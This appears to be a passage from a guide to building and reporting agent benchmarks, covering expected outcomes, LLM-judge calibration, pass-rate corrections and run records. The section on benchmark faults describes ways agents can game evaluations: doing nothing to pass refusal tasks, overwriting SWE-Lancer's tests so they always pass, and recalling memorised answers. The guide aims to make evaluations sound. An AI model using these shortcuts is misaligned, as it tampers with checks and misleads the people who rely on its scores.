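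The checklist is based on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the evaluator reports a success if and only if the agent has solved the task. Case 47 would lack task validity if the test system showed no delivery date, because even a perfect agent couldn't tell that the request was late. It would lack outcome validity if the evaluator checked only the reply, because an agent could refuse in its reply and still pay.

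The published version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting. The researchers used it to score ten popular open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each applicable item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting.

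The individual faults are more informative than these counts, because a small omission counts as much as a fatal one. MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, is one of the seven with a task validity problem only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python.

An agent can sometimes match the expected outcome without doing any work. The best-known example is in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. Some of its customers ask for things that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. τ-bench counts them as passed if the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent that replies with the entire contents of the database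 scores 40%, because a few tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text.

Zhu and colleagues first describe the do-nothing fault as a failure of task validity, but in their detailed assessment they count it under outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for task validity. The two conditions are evidently hard to separate in practice. The remedy is to count a refusal as correct only if the agent also takes a required action, such as telling the customer why it refused.

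The refund team's own definition of success has the same problem. It requires only that the payment and handover records be correct, so an agent that never replied would pass case 47 and every other case that calls for a refusal. The team has to add a condition about the reply.

SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, stores its tests where agents can tamper with them. The tests are in a password-protected ZIP file, but anyone can list the file names and overwrite the contents without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

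KernelBench tests agents on writing small programs for graphics chips. It compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The inputs vary in value but not in shape or arrangement in memory, so a program that fails on other shapes or arrangements can pass. Some tasks are also insensitive to the values. One computes the average of a softmax, whose outputs always add up to one, so the answer is the same for every input of a given size. To estimate the effect of these flaws, researchers had a language model propose more tests, verified them by hand, and ran them on programs from an earlier project. The original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

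OSWorld has the opposite problem. Some of its evaluators look for particular elements on live websites, and those websites have changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, had two faults. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause if a guess is right and learns its contents from the delays. The evaluator looked for the pause command in the database log, but the command can appear there without running. This inflated performance by 32.5%. Another type of attack makes the application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact that server themselves. The researchers became suspicious because agents kept passing in practice runs, and success rates fell by 10% once they blocked direct contact.

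Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench during the study. The project's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, offers patches for the do-nothing fault in τ-bench and the broken OSWorld tasks, though the OSWorld patch will need updates if the websites change again. The repository also suggests putting the SWE-Lancer tests inside a second password-protected archive. For KernelBench, it gives steps to reproduce the fault but no fix. Anyone who reports a score on these benchmarks should name the version and any patches, because two copies with the same name may apply different standards.

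### Tests that demand more than the task

Many faults on the checklist let bad work pass, but OpenAI looked for faults that make good work fail. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the instructions of 59.4% of them. The auditors chose problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, so this doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is faulty. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

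In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program expects. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instructions, so a working solution fails if its author chose another name.

In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra functions. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three faults. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

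A model can still pass such a problem if it remembers the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the software's release history. An expected outcome that depends on unstated details can favor models that have already seen the answers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the advice after auditing that benchmark and finding similar faults.

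Anthropic reports a subtler mismatch in several tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the evaluator required them to exceed it. Claude models stopped at the target, as instructed, and failed, while models that ignored the target did better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the group removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the descriptions were confusing, agents could easily exploit the tasks, or the scoring had errors.

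The refund suite has a similar boundary. If the policy allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery", the team needs to know whether a request on the thirtieth day is in time, and the agent must be able to find the answer in the policy. One case that no agent can pass would limit the suite's pass rate to 59 out of 60, or 98.3%.

### Checks to run and record

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. To test this, two people who know the refund policy score the same sample trials without seeing each other's verdicts. The samples should include borderline cases, since nobody will disagree about an obvious failure such as paying a stranger. In OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers similarly formed their own view of each task before looking at the automated analysis.

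Expert review can miss faulty tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified, but many faulty tests remained. Reviewers struggle to see that a test will reject a valid solution until someone has written that solution.

The team should therefore also run a *reference solution*, one known to be correct, through the evaluator. If that solution fails, either nobody can complete the task or the evaluator is wrong. A reference solution that stopped exactly at the target would have exposed METR's error. But one solution can't show that others will pass. The original repair in the `get_annotation` problem passes because it uses the function name the tests require, but another correct repair could use a different name and fail. A second correct solution should differ from the first wherever the task leaves a choice.

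An agent that does nothing should fail every case. It is also useful to test other crude agents, such as one that refuses everybody or one that pastes the whole policy into each reply. The agent that refuses everybody will pass case 47, which is fine as long as it fails case 12, where the same jacket arrived 9 days ago. Results from real agents can also reveal faults. Anthropic says a pass rate of zero over many trials likely means the task is broken, and Zhu and colleagues suspect a shortcut when agents succeed only on the difficult tasks.

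For the last check, the team notes where the agent could have learned of each of the evaluator's conditions. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. The customer's message doesn't need to contain every rule, because the refund agent can also read the shop's policy and its own instructions. OpenAI's auditors similarly accepted unstated details that a programmer could work out from nearby code.

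### The expected outcome for case 47

After these checks, the refund team replaces its two bad drafts with this:

| Part | Expected outcome for case 47 |
|---|---|
| Final state | The payment and handover records are the same as before the trial. |
| Reply | The agent tells the customer that it can't refund the jacket because the 30-day return period has passed. Any clear wording will do. |
| Forbidden actions | The agent makes a payment, even if it later reverses it. It promises a refund, store credit or anything else that the policy doesn't allow. |
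| Required steps | None. The agent may consult the order and the policy in any order. |
| Handover to staff | This counts as a failure, because the policy settles the case. |
| Scoring | The trial succeeds only if the agent meets every condition. The team also records each condition separately. |

The write-up keeps the results of the checks with the case:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two experts | Two members of the support team scored the same sample trials separately. They disagreed about an offer of store credit, so the team added it to the forbidden actions. |
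| Reference solutions | Two correct refusals with different wording and a different order of lookups both passed. |
| Do-nothing agent | It failed, because the customer received no reply. |
| Conditions stated to the agent | The return period and the rule on store credit are in the policy. The agent's instructions tell it to give a reason for every refusal and to hand over only cases that the policy doesn't settle. |

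The disagreement is worth keeping in the record because a later maintainer might otherwise think the ban on store credit is needlessly strict and delete it. The team should date the checks and repeat them whenever it changes the policy, the agent's instructions or the evaluator.

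## Choosing evaluators and showing that they score correctly

In case 47, a program can check that the payment records haven't changed. An LLM judge or a person has to check that the agent gave the right reason, because the case accepts "any clear wording" and nobody can list every clear wording in advance. Either of them may misjudge the reply. A write-up therefore has to state which evaluator scored each condition and give evidence that the scores are right.

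Anthropic recommends programs where possible, LLM judges where necessary or where a team needs the flexibility, and people mainly to validate the other evaluators. The refund team follows this advice. A program checks the payment and handover records, an LLM judge assesses the explanation in each reply, and support staff label a sample of explanations to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### What each evaluator can observe

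| Evaluator | What it can observe | How it errs | What the write-up must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Records, files, tool calls and anything else it can query or run | It rejects valid results that its author didn't foresee, and misses whatever the code doesn't check | The code and its version, the data it reads, and any tolerances |
| LLM judge | Only the material in its prompt | It credits work that the agent merely describes, varies between runs, and may be stricter or milder than people | The model version and settings, the full prompt and criteria, the inputs, and the rule that turns scores into pass or fail |
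| Person | Whatever the team provides | People tire, differ in strictness, and may favor an agent they recognize | The number of people and their expertise, their instructions and material, what they didn't know, and how they settled disagreements |

A program scores the same result the same way every time, but the score can be wrong because the expected outcome is faulty or the code has gaps. For example, case 47 forbids a payment even if the agent later reverses it, but a program that compares only the customer's balance before and after the trial would miss a reversed payment. Reference solutions can't reveal such a gap, so the team should also run the program on results known to be wrong. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 data-engineering tasks, has a separate scoring script for each task. Each script had to give full marks to the original production code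 and lower marks to a version that experts had deliberately broken. The refund team can do the same with made-up payment records that show a correct refund, a double payment, a refund on the wrong order and a reversed payment.

With an LLM judge, the inputs matter as much as the model. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, can pass a judge either the agent's plain text (`output_text`) or its full output, including tool calls and results (`output_items`). Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* recommends the full output for judges that need the whole interaction. If an agent writes "I've refunded your jacket," a judge that receives only the text can't tell whether the refund took place. Microsoft also advises against using several of its evaluators on conversations that involve certain tools, including web search, because support for those tools is limited.

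*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) documents its judge unusually well. The benchmark asks agents 65 clinical questions, and the judge scores the answers against criteria drawn from recent systematic reviews. The paper names the judge model and its settings, prints the prompt, and lists the inputs: the question, the answer, the sources the agent retrieved, and one criterion with its points. The software stores the versions of the judge, prompt, criteria and scoring code with every score. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether a change in scores came from the agent or the judge. Gumus cites WellnessBench, a set of health conversations with adolescents, where replacing the judge model changed the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points.

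Gumus also tested the judge on empty answers, which should meet no criterion. For 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal, so Gumus reworded the refusal criterion. In a pilot, the judge had missed some citations of sources the agent never retrieved and objected to some valid ones, so a program now compares the citations with the list of retrieved sources.

Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. The team then has to document what happens to those trials, because dropping them would limit the pass rate to replies that were easy to judge. It is safer to send them to a person and report how many there were.

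An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring trials that the agent never finishes. Meng and colleagues ran 16 models on their 100 tasks and gave a zero to the 79 runs that hit the time limit without producing the required result. One model, GLM 5.2, ran out of time on 22 tasks. It came eleventh with 68.8 points, but it averaged 82.1 on the tasks it finished, more than any other model. The higher score may overstate its ability, since the unfinished tasks could have been harder than the rest, but readers need to know the rule to interpret either score.

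Human reviewers can catch errors that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria, but their scores can differ a good deal. Gumus cites an evaluation program in which two reviewers' scores for the same batches were 0.79 standard deviations apart. If one had scored the old version of an agent and the other the new version, the team could have mistaken the difference between the reviewers for progress.

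### Combining several evaluators

A trial of the refund agent must meet every condition, so both the program and the judge have to pass it. Other teams require a minimum weighted total of the scores, or combine the two rules.

Requiring every evaluator to pass a trial is easy to explain, but each evaluator adds its own false alarms. If five evaluators each reject 2% of good trials, and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 10% of good trials will fail. A bad trial can still pass if only one evaluator checks for its fault and that evaluator misses it.

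Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, a benchmark of 320 workplace and everyday tasks, use a mixture. Their score for the result of a trial is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is the share of the task the agent accomplished, and robustness measures how well it recovered from tool errors. Both range from 0 to 1. Safety is either 0 or 1, so a single unsafe action reduces the whole score to 0. A trial passes if its overall score is at least 0.75. An agent with perfect robustness can therefore pass with a completion of only 0.69, which readers would find hard to guess from the word "pass".

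ClawTrack also has a judge score the agent's process, and a trial must reach 0.60 on that score too. One agent found the right answer after eight turns of irrelevant searches. It received a perfect score for the result but 0.38 for the process, so the trial failed. This rule suits developers who want to know whether a success is likely to happen again. The refund team judges the agent mainly by its results, so it doesn't score the process.

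### Where a score becomes a pass

Any evaluator that produces a number needs a cut-off, the score at which one trial passes. The pass threshold, by contrast, applies to the pass rate of the whole suite. Wu and colleagues state their two cut-offs but give no reason for them. Even the best model averages only 0.67 on the process score, so many trials probably score close to the 0.60 cut-off, and moving it slightly could change the pass rates noticeably.

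Software often comes with a default passing score that nobody on the team has thought about. In Copilot Studio, the test method "Compare meaning" scores how closely an agent's answer matches the meaning of the expected answer, and Microsoft sets the default passing score at 50 out of 100. Suppose the refund agent correctly refuses to refund the blue jacket but wrongly gives the reason that the customer has worn it. The reply might well score above 50 and pass. The team's pass rate would then include half-right answers, though nobody at the shop decided they were good enough.

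According to Microsoft's *Choose evaluation methods*, Copilot Studio's "General quality" method passes a reply only if it meets all of the method's criteria, such as relevance and completeness. "Keyword match" requires either any or all of the listed keywords, depending on a setting. "Text similarity" compares wording as well as meaning, which is risky for refusals because "we can refund your jacket" and "we can't refund your jacket" are nearly identical. Readers need to know which method produced a pass rate to interpret it. Teams can report this easily because the results file they can export from Copilot Studio lists the method and passing score for each case.

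Foundry's judges can score from 1 to 5, and Microsoft's example output shows a cut-off of 3. Many replies will score exactly 3 on such a short scale, so the write-up should specify whether a 3 counts as a pass.

To choose a cut-off, the team can have people label a sample of replies as good or bad without seeing the scores, then compare the errors each cut-off would produce. A higher cut-off catches more bad replies but rejects more good ones, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. The team should test its choice on fresh replies, because a cut-off will look best on the sample used to pick it.

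### Validating a judge step by step

To validate an LLM judge, the team settles on a model and prompt, then compares the judge's verdicts with labels from people who know the subject. If the team keeps adjusting the prompt to match those labels, it will need new labels to measure how well the final version agrees with people.

The next step is to draw the trials, which should come from the agent under test and include enough bad replies to show how well the judge spots them. If failures are rare, staff can label replies from practice runs until they have enough bad ones. They should not select the failures by the judge's verdict, because that would leave out every bad reply the judge accepted and make it appear to catch them all.

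Then people label the replies *blind*, without knowing the judge's verdict or which version of the agent wrote the reply. Gumus drew a sample of 52 answers for blind grading and published a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that nobody could swap an answer unnoticed. The physicians who grade the answers will not see the model's name or the judge's decisions, and Gumus fixed the analysis in advance. The grading had not begun when the paper appeared, so there is no evidence yet on how well the judge agrees with physicians.

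At least two people should label each reply independently, and the team should measure how often they agree before it evaluates the judge. If they often disagree, the criteria are probably unclear, and no judge could match all of their labels. They should then either discuss the disagreements and settle on one label for each reply, or rewrite the criteria and start again with new replies.

Finally, the team compares the judge with the settled labels. The labeled sample is called the *calibration set*. The refund agent's has 200 explanations:

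| Staff label | Judge passed | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 147 | 3 | 150 |
| Bad | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of good explanations that the judge passes, here 147 of 150, or 98%. *Specificity* is the share of bad explanations that it rejects, here 35 of 50, or 70%, which means it wrongly passes the other 30%.

The judge and the staff agree on 182 of the 200 explanations, or 91%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything would agree with the staff 75% of the time. If 95% of the explanations were good, that judge would agree 95% of the time without detecting any bad ones.

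*Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the staff and the judge would agree if each kept the same overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The staff passed 75% of the explanations and the judge passed 81%. By chance, both would pass 0.75 × 0.81 = 60.75% of them and both would reject 0.25 × 0.19 = 4.75%, so chance agreement is 65.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655), or 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

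But kappa also depends on how many of the replies are good. The next table keeps the refund judge's sensitivity and specificity the same and changes only the mix:

| Judge | Agreement, 75% good | Kappa, 75% good | Agreement, 95% good | Kappa, 95% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund judge | 91.0% | 0.74 | 96.6% | 0.66 |
| Judge that passes everything | 75.0% | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |

The refund judge is no better or worse in the second mix, but its agreement rises and its kappa falls. Gumus reports two further measures because of this problem. A write-up can also print the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

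### Two studies that seem to disagree

Meng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could replace their scoring scripts, which run an agent's code and check the results. They gave GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same criteria the scripts use, and had each judge score one agent's work on all 100 tasks three times. The scripts gave an average of 74.3 out of 100, while the judges gave 82.1 and 84.4.

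The judges also scored the same work inconsistently. Across repeated scorings, the standard deviation averaged 6.35 points for GLM 5.2 and 1.99 for DeepSeek. On the worst tasks, it exceeded 55 points for GLM 5.2. The judges awarded up to 14.5 points on a criterion worth 5, an error that one line of code could have caught.

Some of the judges' worst errors don't show in the averages. In the tasks on live data streams, the judges gave about 17 points to a solution that deserved 92, and at least 90 to one that deserved 17. Such errors largely cancel out, so the average score for those tasks was only 6 to 8 points too high.

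The paper's claim that the judges more than tripled the score for the agent's working process, from 22.2 to about 75, looks mistaken. The scripts' scores of 22.2 for process and 52.1 for product add up to their overall score of 74.3, so they are apparently points toward that total, while the judges' scores are out of 100. The gap on individual criteria is smaller but still large. For checking its own results, the agent earned 42.4% of the available points from the scripts and more than 80% from the judges.

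Wu and colleagues got a much better result. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores each step of an agent's work on whether it serves the goal, how efficient it is, how well it uses information, and whether the agent checks its results. Three experts scored 50 steps on the same four scales, which produced 200 pairs of scores. Kappa between the judge and the experts' averages was 0.851, close to the 0.874 among the experts.

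The main difference is what the judges could see and what the researchers compared them with. The judges in DataClawEval scored code without being able to run it, although the correct score depended on what happened when it ran. In ClawTrack, the transcript contained the evidence for a judgment such as "this search was irrelevant", and the experts read the same transcript with the same criteria. If Meng and colleagues had asked experts to read the code without running it, the experts might have made the same mistakes as the judges, and kappa could have been high. A kappa of 0.851 is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as experts do, but not that it can tell whether a task was completed correctly, which the study didn't ask it to do.

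The figure also calls for some caution. The 200 pairs are not independent, because each step supplied four pairs and each task supplied two steps. Kappa compares categories, but the average of three scores can fall between two categories. In the paper's example, the judge also gives scores such as 0.9 and 0.5, which aren't on the experts' scale. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they assigned these values to categories.

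The refund judge could easily repeat the failure in DataClawEval if it saw only the reply. The reply doesn't show whether the jacket arrived 41 days ago or 9, so "the return period has passed" would look equally convincing in both cases. The team therefore gives the judge the order and the policy, and gives the full records to the staff who label the explanations.

Two judges can make the same mistake, as both did in DataClawEval, so adding a second judge doesn't solve the problem. Judges that mostly agree can also lead to different conclusions. Gumus had a second judge rescore the answers, and it matched the first on 94% of 8,047 decisions in the benchmark's main condition. But in a smaller sample, it penalized 43% of answers for irrelevant sources, compared with 1% for the first judge. No agent was clearly better than another in the main condition under the first judge's scores, but three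 pairs of agents differed by enough to rank under the second's.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge that makes errors can still produce a useful pass rate if its error rates are known. The refund agent attempts each of its 60 cases five times, and the judge passes 255 of the 300 explanations, or 85.0%. Some of the 255 are bad explanations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the pass rate with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

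The judge passes an explanation either because it is good and the judge recognizes it, or because it is bad and the judge misses the fault. If the true rate is the share of explanations that are really good, then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

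and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, this is (0.85 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.68, or 80.9%. As a check, 80.9% of 300 is about 243 good explanations, of which the judge would pass 238. It would also pass 17 of the 57 bad ones, which brings the total back to 255.

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low above it. For this judge, that point is about 94%, so a nearly perfect agent would look slightly worse than it is.

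The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the team has only 300 explanations, and it has estimated the judge's error rates from only 200 labels. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance includes both:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / 300 + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / 50 + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / 150] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets are about 0.000425, 0.000154 and 0.000085. Dividing their sum by 0.68² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 73.5% to 88.3%. Lee and colleagues recommend a version with an adjustment for small samples, which gives 72.5% to 88.0%, so the write-up should name the formula used. Both versions treat the five attempts at each request as independent,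 but these tend to turn out alike, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

If the team had treated the judge as perfect, it would have reported 85.0% with an interval of 81.0% to 89.0%. The corrected estimate lies just outside that interval.

The correction adjusts the total but doesn't show which of the 255 passes are wrong. Someone who needs to know whether a particular customer got a good explanation still has to read the reply.

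It may also be better to have people label the test replies directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected rate with the result of spending the same labeling effort this way. If the refund team's staff had labeled 200 randomly chosen test explanations, the interval would have been about 5.4 points either way, narrower than the judge's 7.4. The judge becomes worthwhile when there are many more replies to score. With an unlimited number, the same 200 calibration labels would give an interval of about 4.5 points either way. The judge must also be accurate enough. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to beat direct labeling, even with unlimited replies to score. On an easier benchmark, one judge was.

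### Objections to the correction

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees that raw judge scores are biased but warns that the correction can make the estimate worse. The first danger is that the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. The refund judge's J is 0.68, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 1.5. If J were 0.2, it would multiply the error by five. At a J of zero, the judge does no better than chance and the formula is undefined.

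The second danger is calibrating the judge on one agent and reusing the result for another. Suppose a new model writes more polished replies, and the judge now rejects only 50% of the bad explanations instead of 70%. If the true pass rate were still 80.9%, the judge would pass 88.8% of the explanations, and the old calibration would adjust this to 86.5%. The team would report an improvement of more than five points although the explanations were no better.

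Fiedler shows that this can reverse a comparison. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. With one calibration for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. With a separate calibration for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better.

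Fiedler gets better results from *PPI++*. It starts with the share of replies that people labeled good in the calibration set, then adjusts that share by the difference between the judge's pass rates on the test replies and on the calibration set. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so a bad judge does little harm. In the biology comparison, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

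Lee and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the older correction, because it needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same between the calibration set and the test. Methods like PPI++ need both sets to have the same share of good replies. The refund team collected extra bad explanations on purpose, so its calibration set is 75% good. The judge passed 81% of that set and 85% of the test explanations. The simplest method like PPI++ would add the four-point difference to 75% and give 79%, which is too low if the older correction is right.

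The choice therefore depends on how the team collected its labels. If it picked extra failures, it needs the older correction and a judge with a high J. If it labeled a random sample of the agent's test replies, PPI++ is the safer choice, especially with a weak judge. Either way, comparing two agents requires labels for both. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each agent and the difference between the two values, all with intervals. A shared calibration can mislead even when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied and the difference in J could have been due to chance, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

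### The record of the refund judge

The refund team puts the following in its write-up:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the judge scores | The explanation in each reply. A program scores the payment and handover records. |
| Judge | The exact model version, its settings and the full prompt, all fixed before the staff labeled the calibration set |
| Inputs | The customer's request, the agent's reply, the order and the refund policy |
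| Verdict | Pass or fail, with no numerical score and so no cut-off. A person decides any "Unknown". |
| Combination | A trial succeeds only if both the program and the judge pass it. |
| Calibration set | 200 explanations by the same agent from practice runs, with extra bad ones. Staff labeled them without seeing the judge's verdicts. |
| Accuracy | The judge passed 147 of 150 good explanations and rejected 35 of 50 bad ones. J is 0.68. |
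| Share of good explanations | 85.0% according to the judge and 80.9% after the Rogan–Gladen correction. The 95% interval is 73.5% to 88.3%, ignoring repeats within cases. |
| When to validate again | After any change to the judge, the agent or the refund policy |

The 80.9% applies only to explanations, because an agent can explain a refund correctly and still pay the wrong amount. The team can't multiply it by the program's pass rate to get the success rate for whole trials, because an agent that misreads an order is likely to get both the payment and the explanation wrong. To correct the success rate for whole trials, the staff would have to label whole trials and compare their labels with the combined verdict of the program and the judge.

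## Recording the agent, its environment and the runs

The refund judge's error rates hold only for the agent whose explanations the staff labeled. If the shop later changes the model or the instructions, it will need to know exactly what it ran before to decide whether the old figures still apply. The write-up therefore needs a *run record*, which describes the agent, the environment and the trials in enough detail for another team to set up the same test.

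Besides the logs and settings, NAAIMES asks for the provider, the code version and a label that marks each log as a debugging, development or final run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add the cost. A full list for an agent like the shop's looks like this:

| Item | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs | The model behind a name can change |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and any other setting in use | The same model can do better or worse at another setting |
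| Scaffold | Exact version of the code | A new version may retry, shorten the history or stop differently |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | One extra sentence can change when the agent refuses |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, its description and what it allows | An agent can't make a forbidden payment if the tool blocks it |
| Limits | Maximum steps, tokens and time per trial | An agent that runs out of any of these fails, however able it is |
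| Environment | Software image, data, memory limits and the date the agent sees | All of these can change the score |
| Network access | The sites and services within the agent's reach | Websites change, and some contain the answers |
| Simulated user | Its model, instructions and facts | A confused customer can make a good agent fail |
| Evaluators | Versions of the programs, judge and expected outcomes | A new version can reverse verdicts |
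| Trials | Number per case, and every trial that crashed, ran again or left the count | Readers need to know what the pass rate is a share of |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and price | The same pass rate at a hundred times the cost is a different result |

Readers can't correct for a missing setting by guessing its effect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of them, although NAAIMES expects more effort to improve performance in general.

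Permissions in the test should match those in the live system. If the shop's test payment tool rejected refunds above the price paid but the live tool didn't, an agent that tried to refund too much would look safe in the test and then lose the shop money in live use.

### Names that can change

Many providers offer an *alias*, a short model name for whichever version is current. If a write-up gives only the alias, that name may later refer to a different model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the runs because two papers written six months apart can both name "gpt-4o" but have used different models. A dated version name is better than an alias.

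The environment can also change while its name stays the same. A software *image* is a saved copy of the programs and files in which a trial runs. People usually refer to it by a tag, such as `refund-test:latest`, but whoever manages the image can move the tag to a new one. The report should therefore give the image's *digest*, a code computed from its contents that changes if any file changes. Build instructions aren't enough, because two builds from the same instructions can differ. The team should also keep the image itself, because it can't be restored from the digest.

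Customers of a commercial provider get no digest of the model, and the model behind a fixed name can still change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, could return differently compressed copies of a model under one name. NAAIMES suggests comparing a small run with published scores to detect a degraded copy. The refund agent has no published scores, but its team can rerun a few practice cases before each evaluation and look for a sudden drop in the results.

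Evaluators need fixed versions too. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rescored saved τ²-bench trials with newer versions of the benchmark's evaluator. One release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks and reversed the verdict on 77 of 800 trials, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. For four files of telecom trials, the rescoring command misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command reported no error.

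### How the environment changes scores

Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory from one trial can affect the next. The refund agent attempts each case five times. In case 12, where the jacket arrived 9 days ago, the agent should pay the refund. If the team doesn't reset the payment records after the first trial, the agent in the second trial finds that the shop has already refunded the order. It then fails the trial because it sensibly refuses to pay again.

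The current date can cause similar trouble. If the test order has a fixed delivery date and the agent sees today's date, the request in case 12 will be too late a month from now, and a correct refusal will count as a failure. The team has to keep the date the agent sees constant or set delivery dates relative to the current date.

Memory limits have the best measurements. Anthropic investigated them because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing from errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Its system treated the recommended memory for each task both as the guaranteed amount and as the point at which it killed the trial, so a brief spike was fatal. The leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes. The 6-point gap that Anthropic found comes from the experiment that followed, which had six settings. These three show the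 pattern:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The first increase removed more than half of the errors but barely affected the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Only further increases clearly improved the score. The limit also affects which model looks better, because some models benefit more than others from raising it. In one statistical task, some models start by installing large software packages, while others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

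Anthropic recommends that a benchmark state both the guaranteed memory and the limit at which a run is killed, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. How much memory affects scores depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Memory probably matters even less for the refund agent, which mostly reads short records.

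Providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and a team that runs hundreds of trials at once may hit that limit. Requests then wait or fail, and some trials run out of time. Kapoor and colleagues ran trials on hundreds of machines in parallel and warn that such errors may distort their timing data. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but hasn't measured the effect. The run record should give the start times and the number of simultaneous trials.

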